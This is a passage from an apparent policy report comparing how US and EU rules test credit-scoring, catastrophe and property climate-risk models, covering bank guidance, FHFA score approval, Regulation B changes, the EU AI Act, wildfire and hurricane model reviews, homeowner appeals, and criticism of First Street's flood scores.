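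The guidance keeps the three established parts of validation, which are reviewing the model's conceptual soundness, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and ongoing monitoring. It also keeps "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. It covers machine-learning models as well as older statistical ones. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it.

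The federal banking agencies removed much of the detail about how to validate models. The 2011 guidance called for reviewing each model at least once a year and suggested tying validators' pay to the quality of their criticism, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance sets no schedule and makes the quality of validation depend on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the agencies also dropped a discussion of override analysis. In lending, override analysis means checking how loans perform when staff approve people the model would have refused, or the reverse.

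The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the new guidance, also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit-scoring models, which included an appendix on financial safety and legal compliance. The new guidance does not mention credit scoring.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can be relevant to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. They state that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank that doesn't follow it will not face supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) states slightly more narrowly that failure to follow the guidance "alone" will not lead to criticism. In a footnote to the shared text, all three agencies keep the power to act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. An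 examiner could therefore probably criticize a bank whose untested model was causing heavy losses, but not one that had only skipped the tests.

There are decent reasons for the change. The 2011 guidance was never formally binding either, but Orrick reports complaints that it worked more like a rulebook than regulators had intended, especially for community banks. A yearly review of a minor model is a poor use of a validator's time. But credit-scoring models are not minor, and testing is most useful before losses appear. Because examiners' findings are confidential, outsiders will also struggle to learn whether banks are testing less.

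The lighter treatment of purchased models also affects credit scoring, because most banks buy their credit scores. The 2011 guidance called for banks to get evidence from the vendor about how it developed the model. The new text acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data or method, and recommends that banks understand the model as well as they can and compare its results with outcomes. A large bank can make that comparison well with its own loan records, but it may learn little about the model's design.

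Regulation B requires a lender to validate its credit-scoring model only if the model uses an applicant's age. The lender must then develop the model from representative data, validate it using accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically.

### Generative and agentic AI

The agencies excluded generative AI (which produces text and other content) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some independence) from the April guidance because both are new and changing quickly. Banks are supposed to rely on their general risk controls instead. The guidance would therefore not cover a language model that reads applicants' bank statements and judges their credit risk, but it could cover a 1990s scorecard. This seems backward, since the language model is much harder to test. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* similarly criticizes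 leaving bankers to sort out these problems themselves.

The agencies promised that "in the near future" they would ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. This was still only planned on July 9, when the consulting firm Charles River Associates published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December.

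Acting alone, the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners, on November 4. The federal government now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, so the term does not refer only to systems smarter than people. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems and lists credit decisions among their uses. It suggests closer human oversight and more independent validation where a failure would do more harm, even if the technology is simple. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

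That is a sensible way to rank risks, and an automated loan refusal would presumably rank high. But the framework creates no new requirements for banks, as Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out. It sets out what examiners should ask about, and a bank that answers poorly breaks no rule unless its conduct is unsafe or violates another law.

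### How Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac approve a score

None of this guidance applies to Rocket Mortgage or United Wholesale Mortgage, two of the largest US mortgage lenders, because they are not banks. Their credit scores still have to pass a test, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accept only approved models for the loans they buy. FHFA (2019) set out a procedure with four phases:

1. The two companies publish an invitation to developers of credit score models.
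2. They check that each application is complete.
3. They assess the score itself for accuracy, reliability and integrity.
4. They assess how the score would work in their business, including its effects on fair lending, costs and competition.

FHFA then has to approve the companies' decision. A score counts as accurate if it ranks borrowers by their risk of not repaying, and as reliable if it stays accurate through good and bad economic times. A model has integrity if it uses relevant data that reasonably cover a person's credit history. The accuracy test therefore mainly measures how well a score ranks borrowers, which has become important now that two scores share one price list.

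The companies invited applications in February 2020. Classic FICO passed that November, and the two newer models, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, passed in 2022. The developers of VantageScore 4.0 used machine learning for the part that scores people without recent credit activity, and both newer models take into account how a borrower's balances have changed over time. FHFA says that both newer models exceeded the required thresholds, but its account doesn't include the thresholds or the results.

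Lenders did not begin using either new score when it was approved. FHFA originally planned to require both with every loan, but in January 2025 it postponed the change indefinitely after feedback from the industry. In July 2025 it decided to let lenders choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. A trial limited to 50 lenders began on May 1, 2026. Once (2026) reports in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* that by the end of August, lenders had used VantageScore 4.0 on more than 9% of the mortgages that the two companies had turned into securities since the trial began. FHFA opened the score to all the companies' lenders in September.

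Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac don't yet accept loans that rely on FICO 10T. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages for people who often have smaller down payments, decided in April to permit both new scores. It is moving toward adopting FICO 10T in 2027, according to *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore* (Sinnock, 2026). Classic FICO has no retirement date.

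### One price list for two scores

Until the end of September 2026, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a borrower's VantageScore before looking up the upfront fee (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*). This roughly calibrated the two scores by treating a VantageScore of 708 as a Classic FICO score of 688. For loans that settle on or after October 1, both scores use the same fee grid with no subtraction. A borrower with a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708 now gets the fee for 708.

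This is fair only if people with a VantageScore of 708 default about as often as people with a Classic FICO score of 708, which a test of ranking power can't establish. If VantageScore scores most borrowers 20 points too high, the lower fees don't reflect lower risk, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac collect too little to cover their losses. Rocket Mortgage says that its borrowers who saved money with VantageScore saved an average of $1,600 at closing, but that figure doesn't show whether their lower fees matched their risk.

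Letting lenders choose the scoring model creates the same problem as shopping around among AVMs. They can pick a different model for each loan, though they must use the same one for everyone on it. If two unbiased scores each miss a borrower's true standing by about 20 points at random, always using the higher one overstates that standing by up to about 11 points on average. The companies validated each model separately, so their tests did not cover lenders picking the better result. FHFA says it will develop safeguards as appropriate.

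Outsiders can check some of this. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have published VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of past loans since July 2024, and added FICO 10T scores in July 2026. The data cover loans they bought from April 2013 to September 2025. Researchers can compare the default rate at a given number on one score with the rate at the same number on another, which is the right test for the new fee grid.

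Lenders had already used Classic FICO to screen out many low scorers, so the borrowers in the data differ less on Classic FICO than applicants do. This makes Classic FICO look worse at ranking borrowers than it is, and could make its rivals look better by comparison. The data also include few of the people whom older models could not score. Once's article says that VantageScore 4.0 can score about 33 million more adults than the FICO models, but gives no source for the figure. No one can check how accurately it scores them until enough of them have had mortgages for several years.

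### Unequal results after the Regulation B change

A model can rank applicants well and be well calibrated, yet still lead a lender to refuse one group far more often than another. Suppose a lender has two models. The first rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer 74.0% of the time, and the second 73.8%. With either model, the lender would approve 60% of white applicants, but it would approve 42% of Black applicants with the first and 50% with the second. Under the theory of disparate impact, a lender using the first model could have to justify not switching to the second. That gave lenders a legal reason to look for models with smaller gaps between groups, which they can sometimes find with little loss of accuracy, as researchers found for house prices.

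In April 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective in July. Lenders still may not treat people differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic, or deliberately use a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for one.

When the CFPB proposed the change in November 2025, it argued mainly from the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court relied on phrases about the effects of a practice when it accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws. The credit law lacks such phrases and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics. Supporters of the rule add that the threat of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to adjust their models until the results for each race look similar, which could itself be discrimination.

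Opponents reply that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed an effects test for credit, and that Regulation B had reflected this ever since. They also argue that a rule against deliberate discrimination does little to constrain a model, because the software that fits it has no intentions and can combine harmless-looking inputs into a close substitute for race without any developer noticing.

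The CFPB's reading of the statute is plausible, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit. Opponents of the change have the better practical argument, particularly for machine learning, because a regulator that looks only for intent will usually find none. Testing outcomes is often the only way to notice discrimination, and the change removes a strong reason to test.

Lenders still have some reasons to keep testing. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages, and state law can apply to other loans. In July 2025, for example, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, including a claim that it had failed to test its AI underwriting for unequal effects. Courts can also interpret the federal credit law differently from the CFPB. But that law protects lenders that follow a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court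 later overturns the rule, so the federal legal risk for car loans and credit cards is now small.

### The EU's high-risk duties

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, apart from systems that detect fraud. It does the same for AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance, but not for home or car insurance. Some systems in the Act's high-risk areas are exempt if they play only a minor role, but credit-scoring systems can't be, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. An older scorecard may fall outside the Act if it doesn't count as AI.

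The company that develops a high-risk system must:

- manage its risks for as long as it is in use
- check the training and test data for errors, gaps and bias
- keep technical documentation and design the system to record events automatically
- design it so that people can oversee it
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions for use

Unlike the US guidance, these duties are enforceable, with the same maximum fines as for breaches of Article 50. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, and the developer of a credit-scoring system, not an outside body, checks that it complies. The Act may therefore require less independence in testing than US regulators did in 2011. Lenders and insurers that use these systems must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights and report the results to the authorities.

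The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, mainly because the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. A transitional provision may matter more than the postponement, because a private company's system that is already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only after a significant change to its design. Lenders can keep a scoring model for many years, so some models that assess Europeans could stay outside these duties well into the 2030s.

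### Who sees the test results

| Rules | Who runs the tests | Who sees the results | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank guidance | The bank, or a firm it hires | The bank, and its examiners if they ask | Nothing |
| FHFA procedure | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | The two companies and FHFA | Which models passed, and the scores on past loans |
| Regulation B | Lenders that choose to compare outcomes between groups | The lender, and regulators if they ask | Nothing |
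| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The developer | The authorities, and in part the lenders that use the system | The stated accuracy, in a public database |

When US lenders refuse applicants, they must tell them what lowered their credit scores. But no US rule gives borrowers the results of tests on the scoring models, which would show how far to trust the scores. Researchers can use federal mortgage data to compare lenders' approval rates by race, but the public version leaves out credit scores, so they can't easily tell how much of a gap in approval rates the scores explain.

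Outsiders can check the FHFA procedure most fully, since anyone with statistical skills can repeat the main tests on real loans. But the data cover loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought and provide little information about car loans or credit cards.

The EU database will cover more kinds of lending. Developers must register their systems there and include the instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy. But developers have some freedom in choosing how to measure accuracy. One could publish a high Gini coefficient and no calibration figures, and a borrower who looked it up would not know whether people rated at a 2% risk of default actually default about 2% of the time.

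## Insurance risk models: state approval and the homeowner's right to appeal

Lenders can test a credit score within a year or two, but insurers can't test a hurricane or wildfire model that way because the worst disasters may strike a given town once a century or less often. Some US states instead examine how a model works before insurers may use it to set premiums, and some let homeowners see and challenge their property's risk score.

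### How simulated disasters become a premium

A catastrophe model simulates thousands of years of hurricanes, fires or floods to estimate what they would cost an insurer. According to the *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, 2025), a typical hurricane model generates storms and their tracks, calculates the wind at each building, converts the wind into damage, and converts the damage into the amount insurance would pay. This older kind of model combines physics, engineering and historical records, though developers can use machine learning in parts of it.

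Suppose a model simulates 10,000 years for a house insured for $400,000, where the owner pays the first $8,000 of each loss (the deductible).

| Worst storm of the year | Years | Damage | Insurer pays | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,250 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Weak | 500 | $8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Strong | 200 | $40,000 | $32,000 | $6.4 million |
| Severe | 50 | $200,000 | $192,000 | $9.6 million |
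| Total | 10,000 | | | $16 million |

The insurer would pay $16 million over 10,000 years, or $1,600 a year on average. In general:

Average annual loss = Σ rᵢ × max(Dᵢ − d, 0)

Here rᵢ is the yearly chance of storm type i, Dᵢ is the damage it does, and d is the deductible. Strong storms contribute 0.02 × $32,000 = $640 and severe storms contribute 0.005 × $192,000 = $960.

The premium also has to cover other losses, expenses and profit. If theft, kitchen fires and the like cost $800 a year on average, and expenses and profit take 25% of the premium, the premium is ($1,600 + $800) ÷ 0.75 = $3,200. The insurer also uses the model to add up losses across all its houses in each simulated year. From these totals it can estimate, for example, the loss it has only a 1% chance of exceeding in a year, called a probable maximum loss. This helps it decide how much reinsurance (insurance for insurers)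 to buy, which premiums must also cover.

Severe storms strike this house once in 200 years but account for 60% of the expected hurricane payments. If they struck once in 100 years instead, the average annual hurricane loss would be $2,560 and the premium would rise 40% to $4,480. Fifty years of local records would do little to show which rate is right, because the chance of seeing no severe storm in that time is 78% at the lower rate and 61% at the higher one. Regulators therefore have to judge a catastrophe model largely by how its developers built it.

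### A risk score for one house

A property risk score rates a house's exposure to a hazard as a single number or class. For wildfire, the supplier of the score locates the address on a map, looks up conditions there, such as vegetation and slope, and may add details of the building. Some suppliers get the score from a simulation, while others use machine learning to find what burned houses had in common. The insurer groups the scores into classes and sets a price for each class.

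A small error in a score near the edge of a class can raise the owner's premium or end their coverage. Suppose an insurer charges $600 a year for wildfire risk on houses that score 60 or less, charges $900 from 61 to 80, and refuses to insure anything higher. The owner of a house that scores 62 pays $300 more than the owner of one that scores 60. If the supplier wrongly places the house at the roadside end of a long driveway, next to a neighbor's trees, the owner could pay an extra $300 a year, or lose the policy if the score rises above 80.

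### Florida's hurricane commission

Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology in 1995, partly to settle disagreements among actuaries about how to project hurricane losses. Under state law, an insurer filing home insurance rates must use methods or models that the commission has found accurate or reliable, and may not adjust them. The commission revises its standards every odd-numbered year. The current edition, adopted on October 28, 2025, has 38 standards on subjects such as weather, statistics, building damage, insurance calculations and software.

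A team of outside experts first examines the model at the developer's offices. In May 2025, the team spent three days at Florida International University reviewing the university's hurricane model, according to the commission's *Professional Team Report* (2025). The experts can read the source code and do a "code dive", following one feature from its written specification through the code to its tests. Developers also run the model on standard hypothetical houses. One is a 1980 wood-frame house with a gable roof and unprotected windows and doors. Another, from 2007, has protected openings and a hip roof held to the walls by metal straps. The model should predict smaller losses for the newer house.

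Developers must also compare the model's results with real insurance claims, including those of Citizens, the insurer that Florida's government created for people who can't find cover elsewhere. They can keep the Citizens comparison secret.

The commission then meets the developer in a closed session to discuss trade secrets. Members receive numbered paper copies, which the developer collects before anyone leaves the room. The commission may not vote in this session. It votes afterward in a public meeting, where the model must win a majority on every standard. If the model fails any standard, the developer can appeal within 30 days. If the appeal fails, the developer has to wait for the next edition of the standards.

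This is a much closer inspection than US regulators require for credit scores or automated valuation models, but it doesn't produce an error rate. The commission defines "accurate" as meeting its standards and says the word can't mean exact agreement with known facts. A model is "reliable" if repeated use gives statistically similar results, without known bias. This seems sensible to test, given how rare severe storms are. But a homeowner who hears that the state found a model accurate would probably assume someone had measured its errors.

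The commission also reviews each model separately, so two accepted models could estimate quite different losses for the same house. An insurer could then choose the one that supports a higher premium, much as a lender could shop among credit scores. *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* offers a partial safeguard by providing for a public hurricane model that state insurance regulators can use to check rate filings.

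The process depends heavily on having enough experts. On November 1, 2025, five of the commission's 12 seats were vacant, including those for experts in meteorology, statistics and computer systems. The outside team covers all of these subjects, but it only verifies information, while the commission judges whether a model is appropriate.

#### Machine learning in hurricane models

The 2025 edition is the first with standards for AI, which the commission defines as machine-learning models that process or generate text, code, data or images, among other things. Developers must document which AI models they use in the weather, damage and insurance parts of a hurricane model, and how they trained those models and measured their effectiveness. If AI helps write the software, another standard requires a policy on permitted uses, checks on the output, and a named person or team in charge.

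Neither standard sets a minimum level of performance for the AI. The rules also require more public disclosure about AI that writes code than about AI that directly affects the results. The developer must describe its use of AI for coding in its public application. For the weather, damage and insurance parts, the outside team reviews the details of the AI during its audit, and the developer presents them to the commission in the closed session. The developer must omit from that session anything that a contract with another company forbids it to disclose, which could become a problem if developers license AI components.

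### California's review of wildfire models

California used to make insurers base the catastrophe part of their overall rates on past losses instead of catastrophe models for wildfire. The California Department of Insurance (2025) says that these models have existed for more than 20 years and that every other state lets insurers use them to set rates. New regulations in December 2024 provided for their use in California, and in return insurers commit to write more policies in higher-risk areas.

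The models go through a review called a pre-application required information determination, in which a Model Advisor in the department decides what information insurers must submit about a model when they request rates based on it. Verisk's wildfire simulation was the first to finish, on July 24, 2025, after five months. The department's *Public Notice of the Issuance of a Pre-Application Required Information Determination* (2025) describes 13 meetings with Verisk and members of the public. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that often challenges insurance rates, was a party to the review. Karen Clark & Company's simulation finished next, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and Moody's announced on August 4 that its own had passed, in *Moody's Wildfire Risk Model Successfully Completes California Department of Insurance Review Process* (2025).

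| | Florida, hurricane | California, wildfire |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A commission, by majority vote on each standard | The department's Model Advisor |
| Who takes part in the detailed review | Outside experts | The Model Advisor, the developer and public participants |
| Details of the model | Trade secrets stay confidential | Required information becomes public when an insurer files a rate that relies on the model |
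| How long acceptance lasts | Until November 1, 2029, under the 2025 standards | Four years, unless the model changes substantively |

California gives outsiders more access, because consumer groups can question the developer during the review and study the required information once an insurer uses the model. In Florida, more people take part in the decision, and the state specifies the exact requirements a model must meet. California's Model Advisor also ran test cases that varied features such as vegetation, buildings and policy terms. According to the notice, the results were logically consistent with the model's methodology and with validation results Verisk disclosed during the review. But the notice doesn't show how closely the model's losses matched those from actual fires.

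### A national registry for model developers

Few states could afford a review like Florida's for every model, and regulators have more power over insurers than over the companies that sell models to insurers. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state insurance regulators coordinate their rules, has been working on both problems, but its proposals have no legal force unless states adopt them.

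The NAIC's *12/9/25 Exposure Draft* (2025) proposed that data and model vendors register, give regulators access, and file their models in states that asked for them. In February 2026, the American Council of Life Insurers' *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026) argued that a compulsory framework was unnecessary because the NAIC already had guidance on AI from vendors. In March, the regulators agreed to begin with a registry and models for pricing and underwriting (deciding whom to insure), according to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

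The July 8 draft of the NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026) covers property and casualty insurance, including home and car insurance. Registration would be voluntary. A vendor that registered would describe how it governs its models, list the insurers that bought them, and promise to answer regulators' questions by set deadlines. Every year, a senior leader at the vendor would have to attest that the models comply with the law in each state where insurers use them. Regulators could also ask for validation results, tests for bias and records of changes. Insurers would remain fully responsible for the models they use.

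Although the draft uses the word "voluntary," it would let a regulator bar insurers in the state from using a model if the vendor didn't provide the information the regulator asked for, whether or not the vendor had registered.

The registry would do much less for the public. The NAIC would keep vendors' submissions confidential and share material that a vendor marked confidential only with states that can legally protect it. The draft says vendors should explain how consumers can see and correct their records, but it gives consumers no right to appeal a score. According to the NAIC, the working group discussed comments on August 12 and did not adopt the draft at that meeting.

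### What insurers must tell homeowners in California

A state-approved model can still give a homeowner the wrong score, for example if the supplier's data wrongly lists the roof as wood. California addressed this in 2022 with section 2644.9 of its Code of Regulations, *Consideration of Mitigation Factors; Wildfire Risk Models*. The section applies to any model or factor that an insurer uses to price wildfire risk, whether or not it uses machine learning. It requires the insurer to give the policyholder or applicant their score or class in writing, with an explanation. Anyone who disagrees can appeal to the insurer by phone or in writing. The insurer must acknowledge the appeal within 10 days and decide within 30. If the owner is still unhappy, they can ask the Department of Insurance for help.

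Insurers must also charge less for homes whose owners have reduced the risk, for example by installing a fire-resistant roof or vents. Models that insurers file with the state are open to the public, even if the developer claims they are trade secrets.

Consumer groups object that insurers must give notice about prices but not about refusals of cover. As worded, the rule does apply only to insurers that use a score to divide customers into price groups or add a surcharge. In the earlier example, the insurer would have to tell the owner of the house that scored 62 why they paid $300 more. If it used scores above 80 only to refuse cover, this rule would not require it to tell the owner of a house that scored 85 anything, although that owner has more to lose.

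Insurers object to the cost of these duties and argue that discounts can leave total premiums too low to cover losses. Suppose an insurer needs $2.4 million from 1,000 homes and charges each $2,400. If it has to give 400 of them a 15% discount, it collects $144,000 less and must raise the full price to $2,553 to make up the difference. This is fair if the 400 homes cost 15% less to insure. The objection is strongest when a regulator requires the discount but delays or refuses the increase for everyone else, or when there isn't enough claims data to know whether 15% is right.

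### Colorado's broader notice and narrower appeal

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1182* (2025) also covers refusals. It took effect on July 1, 2026, and applies when an insurer uses a wildfire score to price a home policy, decide whether to offer one, or decline to renew it. Insurers must give applicants the score within 15 days of a completed application and include it with any nonrenewal notice. Because the law covers policies issued or renewed after it took effect, someone who renewed an annual policy in June 2026 may not get a notice until June 2027.

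The notice must include:

- the range of possible scores and where this house falls within it
- the main features of the property that affected the score
- how much each step to reduce the risk could change the score
- a warning that other insurers may use different models and reach different scores

This is more useful than the reasons US lenders give for refusing credit, because lenders need not say how much any change would help. The owner of the house with a score of 62 could learn, for example, that clearing brush would lower the score to 55 and move the house into the cheaper class.

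Colorado gives insurers the same 10 and 30 days to handle an appeal as California, but its right to appeal seems narrower. Anyone who disagrees with a score can appeal in California, while Colorado's law gives the right to people whose score or discount is inaccurate and who provide evidence of work to reduce the risk. For work on the house itself, that evidence is a certificate from a program that checks the work, such as the insurance industry's Wildfire Prepared Home designation. On a strict reading, an owner whose house is in the wrong place on the map might not qualify without a certificate. Colorado also treats the models that insurers file as trade secrets, so outsiders can't check them.

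| | California, section 2644.9 | Colorado, HB25-1182 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that trigger a notice | Pricing | Pricing, refusal and nonrenewal |
| Who can appeal | Anyone who disagrees with their score | People with an inaccurate score or discount and evidence of work to reduce the risk |
| Who decides the appeal | The insurer | The insurer |
| Model filings | Open to the public | Trade secrets |

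Neither rule requires insurers to publish how many appeals they receive or scores they correct. Insurers have to send rejected appeals to the state only on request, so regulators could easily miss a pattern of weak decisions. Requiring insurers to report the number of appeals, the outcomes and the reasons would be inexpensive, and would show whether errors came mostly from records about houses or from the models.

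The insurer also decides the appeal, although it usually didn't build the model. It can fairly easily correct the record of a roof, but it is less able to resolve a complaint that the model overstates the danger on a whole hillside, which is a matter for state review. Neither rule covers scores that insurers don't use, such as the climate-risk scores on property listings that have led to lawsuits against the data company First Street.

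### Oregon's wildfire map

After fires in September 2020 destroyed more than 4,000 homes and other buildings, Oregon's legislature ordered a public, statewide map of wildfire hazard. The map was meant to inform residents, direct help to the most exposed places, and show where owners would have to clear vegetation and use fire-resistant materials. *Policy and Implementation Insights from Oregon's SB 762/80 Wildfire Hazard Mapping Process* (Casey, 2025) traces what happened through interviews, public meetings and the state's records of appeals.

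Oregon State University published the state's wildfire risk map on June 30, 2022. The map used fire simulations to place each property in one of five risk classes. The state wrote to owners in the top two classes, but the letters gave few details of the rules to come. Owners had 60 days to appeal. The state received about 2,200 appeals and 3,000 phone calls, and it moved one public meeting online because of threats of violence. It withdrew the map on August 4, ending the appeals before deciding them. The state kept the appeals to identify areas that needed a closer look, according to the State of Oregon's *Appeals process suspended*.

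The main problem was that the law required a map based on broad-area data about climate, weather, terrain and vegetation, but applied it to individual lots. One resident told Casey about spending thousands of dollars on a metal roof and on clearing trees, neither of which affected the map. Oregon's map measured the hazard around a house, not how well the house would withstand a fire. Like a credit model that gives every borrower the same risk, it could be right on average for a neighborhood without distinguishing houses with metal roofs from those without.

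A 2023 law cut the number of classes to three and created formal appeals before an independent state hearings office. Officials held public meetings across the state before publishing the new map in January 2025, but it met the same opposition. On February 17, Governor Tina Kotek paused appeals until the legislative session ended, because they would be pointless if lawmakers scrapped the map, according to Willamette Week's *Lawmakers and Gov. Tina Kotek Try to Control Damage From Fire Maps* (2025).

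Oregon lawmakers repealed the state's wildfire hazard map in June 2025 because it did not correctly show how conditions varied between properties, according to the Oregon Senate Majority Office's *Broad-based Collaboration Will Replace Flawed Wildfire Maps to Protect Oregon Communities* (2025). Aton's *Oregon abandons wildfire risk maps* (2025) reports that the legislature's only professional firefighter cast the only vote against the repeal in the final round. California, Arizona and New Mexico have had wildfire hazard maps for years, and Washington ordered one in 2024, according to OPB's *Oregon Legislature repeals contested wildfire hazard map* (2025).

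Many owners had feared that Oregon's wildfire map would raise their insurance premiums, although the state had barred insurers from using it to set prices or choose customers. Insurers could therefore keep using their own scores after the repeal, but owners lost the only wildfire rating that they could inspect online and had been able to contest before a state body.

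## Climate-risk scores on property listings

First Street, a New York data company, rates almost every home in the United States from 1 to 10 for its risk of flood, fire, wind, heat and poor air. Buyers see the scores free on property websites, near the price. Florida and California examine the catastrophe models that insurers use to set rates, but no regulator approves models whose scores go straight to home buyers. Owners also have no right to appeal these scores, though Californians can appeal a wildfire score that their insurer uses.

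First Street began as a nonprofit and moved its models into a for-profit company in 2024. It also sells data to banks and insurers, and MSCI, a financial data company, agreed in June 2026 to buy it for $120 million. These details come from the Nebraska Attorney General's *Complaint*, which opened a lawsuit against First Street in August 2026. The complaint is one side's case, and although it quotes much of the research on the scores, the state chose which studies and passages to include.

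### How a house gets its flood score

The flood score comes mainly from an older kind of model, a physical simulation of moving water, rather than from machine learning. Developers of such models work in four steps:

1. They estimate how much water storms, rivers and the sea could bring in events of different rarity, now and decades from now.
2. They simulate where the water flows across a map of the terrain and how deep it gets.
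3. They compare the water with the position and height of each building.
4. They combine the yearly chances of flooding into a chance over 30 years, the length of a typical mortgage, and convert the result to a score.

If the yearly chance p stays the same, the chance of at least one flood in 30 years is 1 − (1 − p)³⁰.

| Chance of a flood each year | Average gap between floods | Chance of at least one flood in 30 years |
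|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 years | 6% |
| 1% | 100 years | 26% |
| 4.4% | 23 years | 74% |
| 14.2% | 7 years | 99% |

First Street gives a score of 6 or higher to every home with at least a 99% chance of flooding over 30 years. As with credit scores, the outcome for one home is rarely enough to show that its score was wrong.

### Where the precision fails

According to the complaint, First Street maps the terrain in squares 30 meters wide, roughly the size of a suburban lot, then "downscales" the results to squares 3 meters wide. Nebraska calls the downscaling speculative, which seems only partly fair because modelers usually do it by laying the simulated water level over a finer map of the ground.

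Suppose one square on the coarse map contains a street at 100 feet above sea level and a house at 106 feet, with an average height of 103 feet. If the simulated water reaches 104 feet, the coarse map puts the whole square, including the house, under a foot of water. The finer map shows four feet of water in the street and a dry house, but it can't correct an error in the simulated water level. If the simulation left out a storm drain that would have kept the water at 101 feet, the finer map would show a second house, at 103 feet, flooding when it would have stayed dry. In 2020, the Association of State Floodplain Managers objected that First Street's analysis did not model roads, bridges, culverts and dams.

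First Street also makes assumptions about buildings. It acknowledges in some of its materials that the scores can't account for steps an owner has taken to keep water out, and it calculates scores even where it lacks important data on elevation or drainage. It also sometimes uses the wrong address. After the *Wall Street Journal* asked about a New Hampshire home whose score of 9 was linked to a report for another address, First Street corrected the address and the score fell to 7.

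The complaint describes a house in Asheville, North Carolina, that scored 10 but stayed dry when Hurricane Helene flooded the city. Some neighboring houses on lower ground had lower scores. First Street wrote to the owners that the house was in an "area of known limitation within our model" and that it had less confidence in the result, then removed the rating. If Nebraska describes the letter correctly, the company could tell that some scores were less reliable than others, but buyers had seen the 10 with no sign of this.

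### How often flood models agree

In a 2024 paper, *National-Scale Flood Hazard Data Unfit for Urban Risk Management*, Jochen Schubert, Katharine Mach and Brett Sanders compared First Street's flood data with another model and found only a 24% chance that the two would agree on whether a property was at risk. Bloomberg found a 21% match in Los Angeles the same year between First Street's data and a model from the University of California, Irvine. Sanders works at Irvine, so the two results may not be independent.

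Such low figures presumably count only homes that at least one model flags. Suppose a city has 10,000 homes, and First Street's model and another model each flag 1,000 of them, with 387 in common. Those 387 are 24% of the 1,613 homes that at least one model flags. Neither model flags the other 8,387 homes, so the two give the same result for 88% of all homes. But if a buyer is looking at a home that First Street flagged, there is a 61% chance that the other model did not flag it.

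Neither these comparisons nor a comparison with the flood maps of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can show which model is wrong. First Street says it finds more than twice as many properties at risk of a 100-year flood as the government does, mostly along small streams. FEMA's maps largely leave out flooding from heavy rain, so some of the difference is probably real risk that the maps miss.

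Insurance claims are a better test because they record what happened. Dominick Dusseau, Zachary Zobel and Christopher Schwalm compared seven flood models with federal flood insurance claims in *Validation and Comparison of U.S. Loss Estimates from Catastrophe Flood Models* (2026). Estimates from Verisk, KatRisk and Moody's came within 4% of past losses, while First Street's were about twice those losses. First Street also predicted 1.38 times as many flooded properties as the claims showed. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people with federal flood insurance tend to live in the riskiest places.

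The result is limited because developers often tune insurers' models to past claims, which makes a close match easier, and because claims miss losses that owners never reported. But Matthew Eby, First Street's founder and chief executive, responded to the 2024 paper by saying that real floods and past claims were the best check on a model. According to Nebraska, the company has not publicly responded to the 2026 results.

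Overestimating how many properties flood affects the 1-to-10 scores more than overestimating damage does, because the scores depend heavily on how likely a home is to flood. If First Street overstated every home's yearly chance of flooding by a factor of 1.38, a home it rated at 1% would face about 0.7%, and its 30-year chance would be 20% instead of 26%. Some owners have complained that one house scores 9 while the one next door scores 1, and an average error of that size can't explain such a gap. Errors at particular addresses are probably a bigger problem than the general tendency to overestimate.

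Other companies' scores have the same weakness. The Climate Financial Risk Forum, a UK group of regulators and financial firms, compared 13 suppliers in 2025, including First Street. It found that some could rate a property as highly exposed to flooding while others rated it as not exposed.

### Zillow removes the scores and Redfin keeps them

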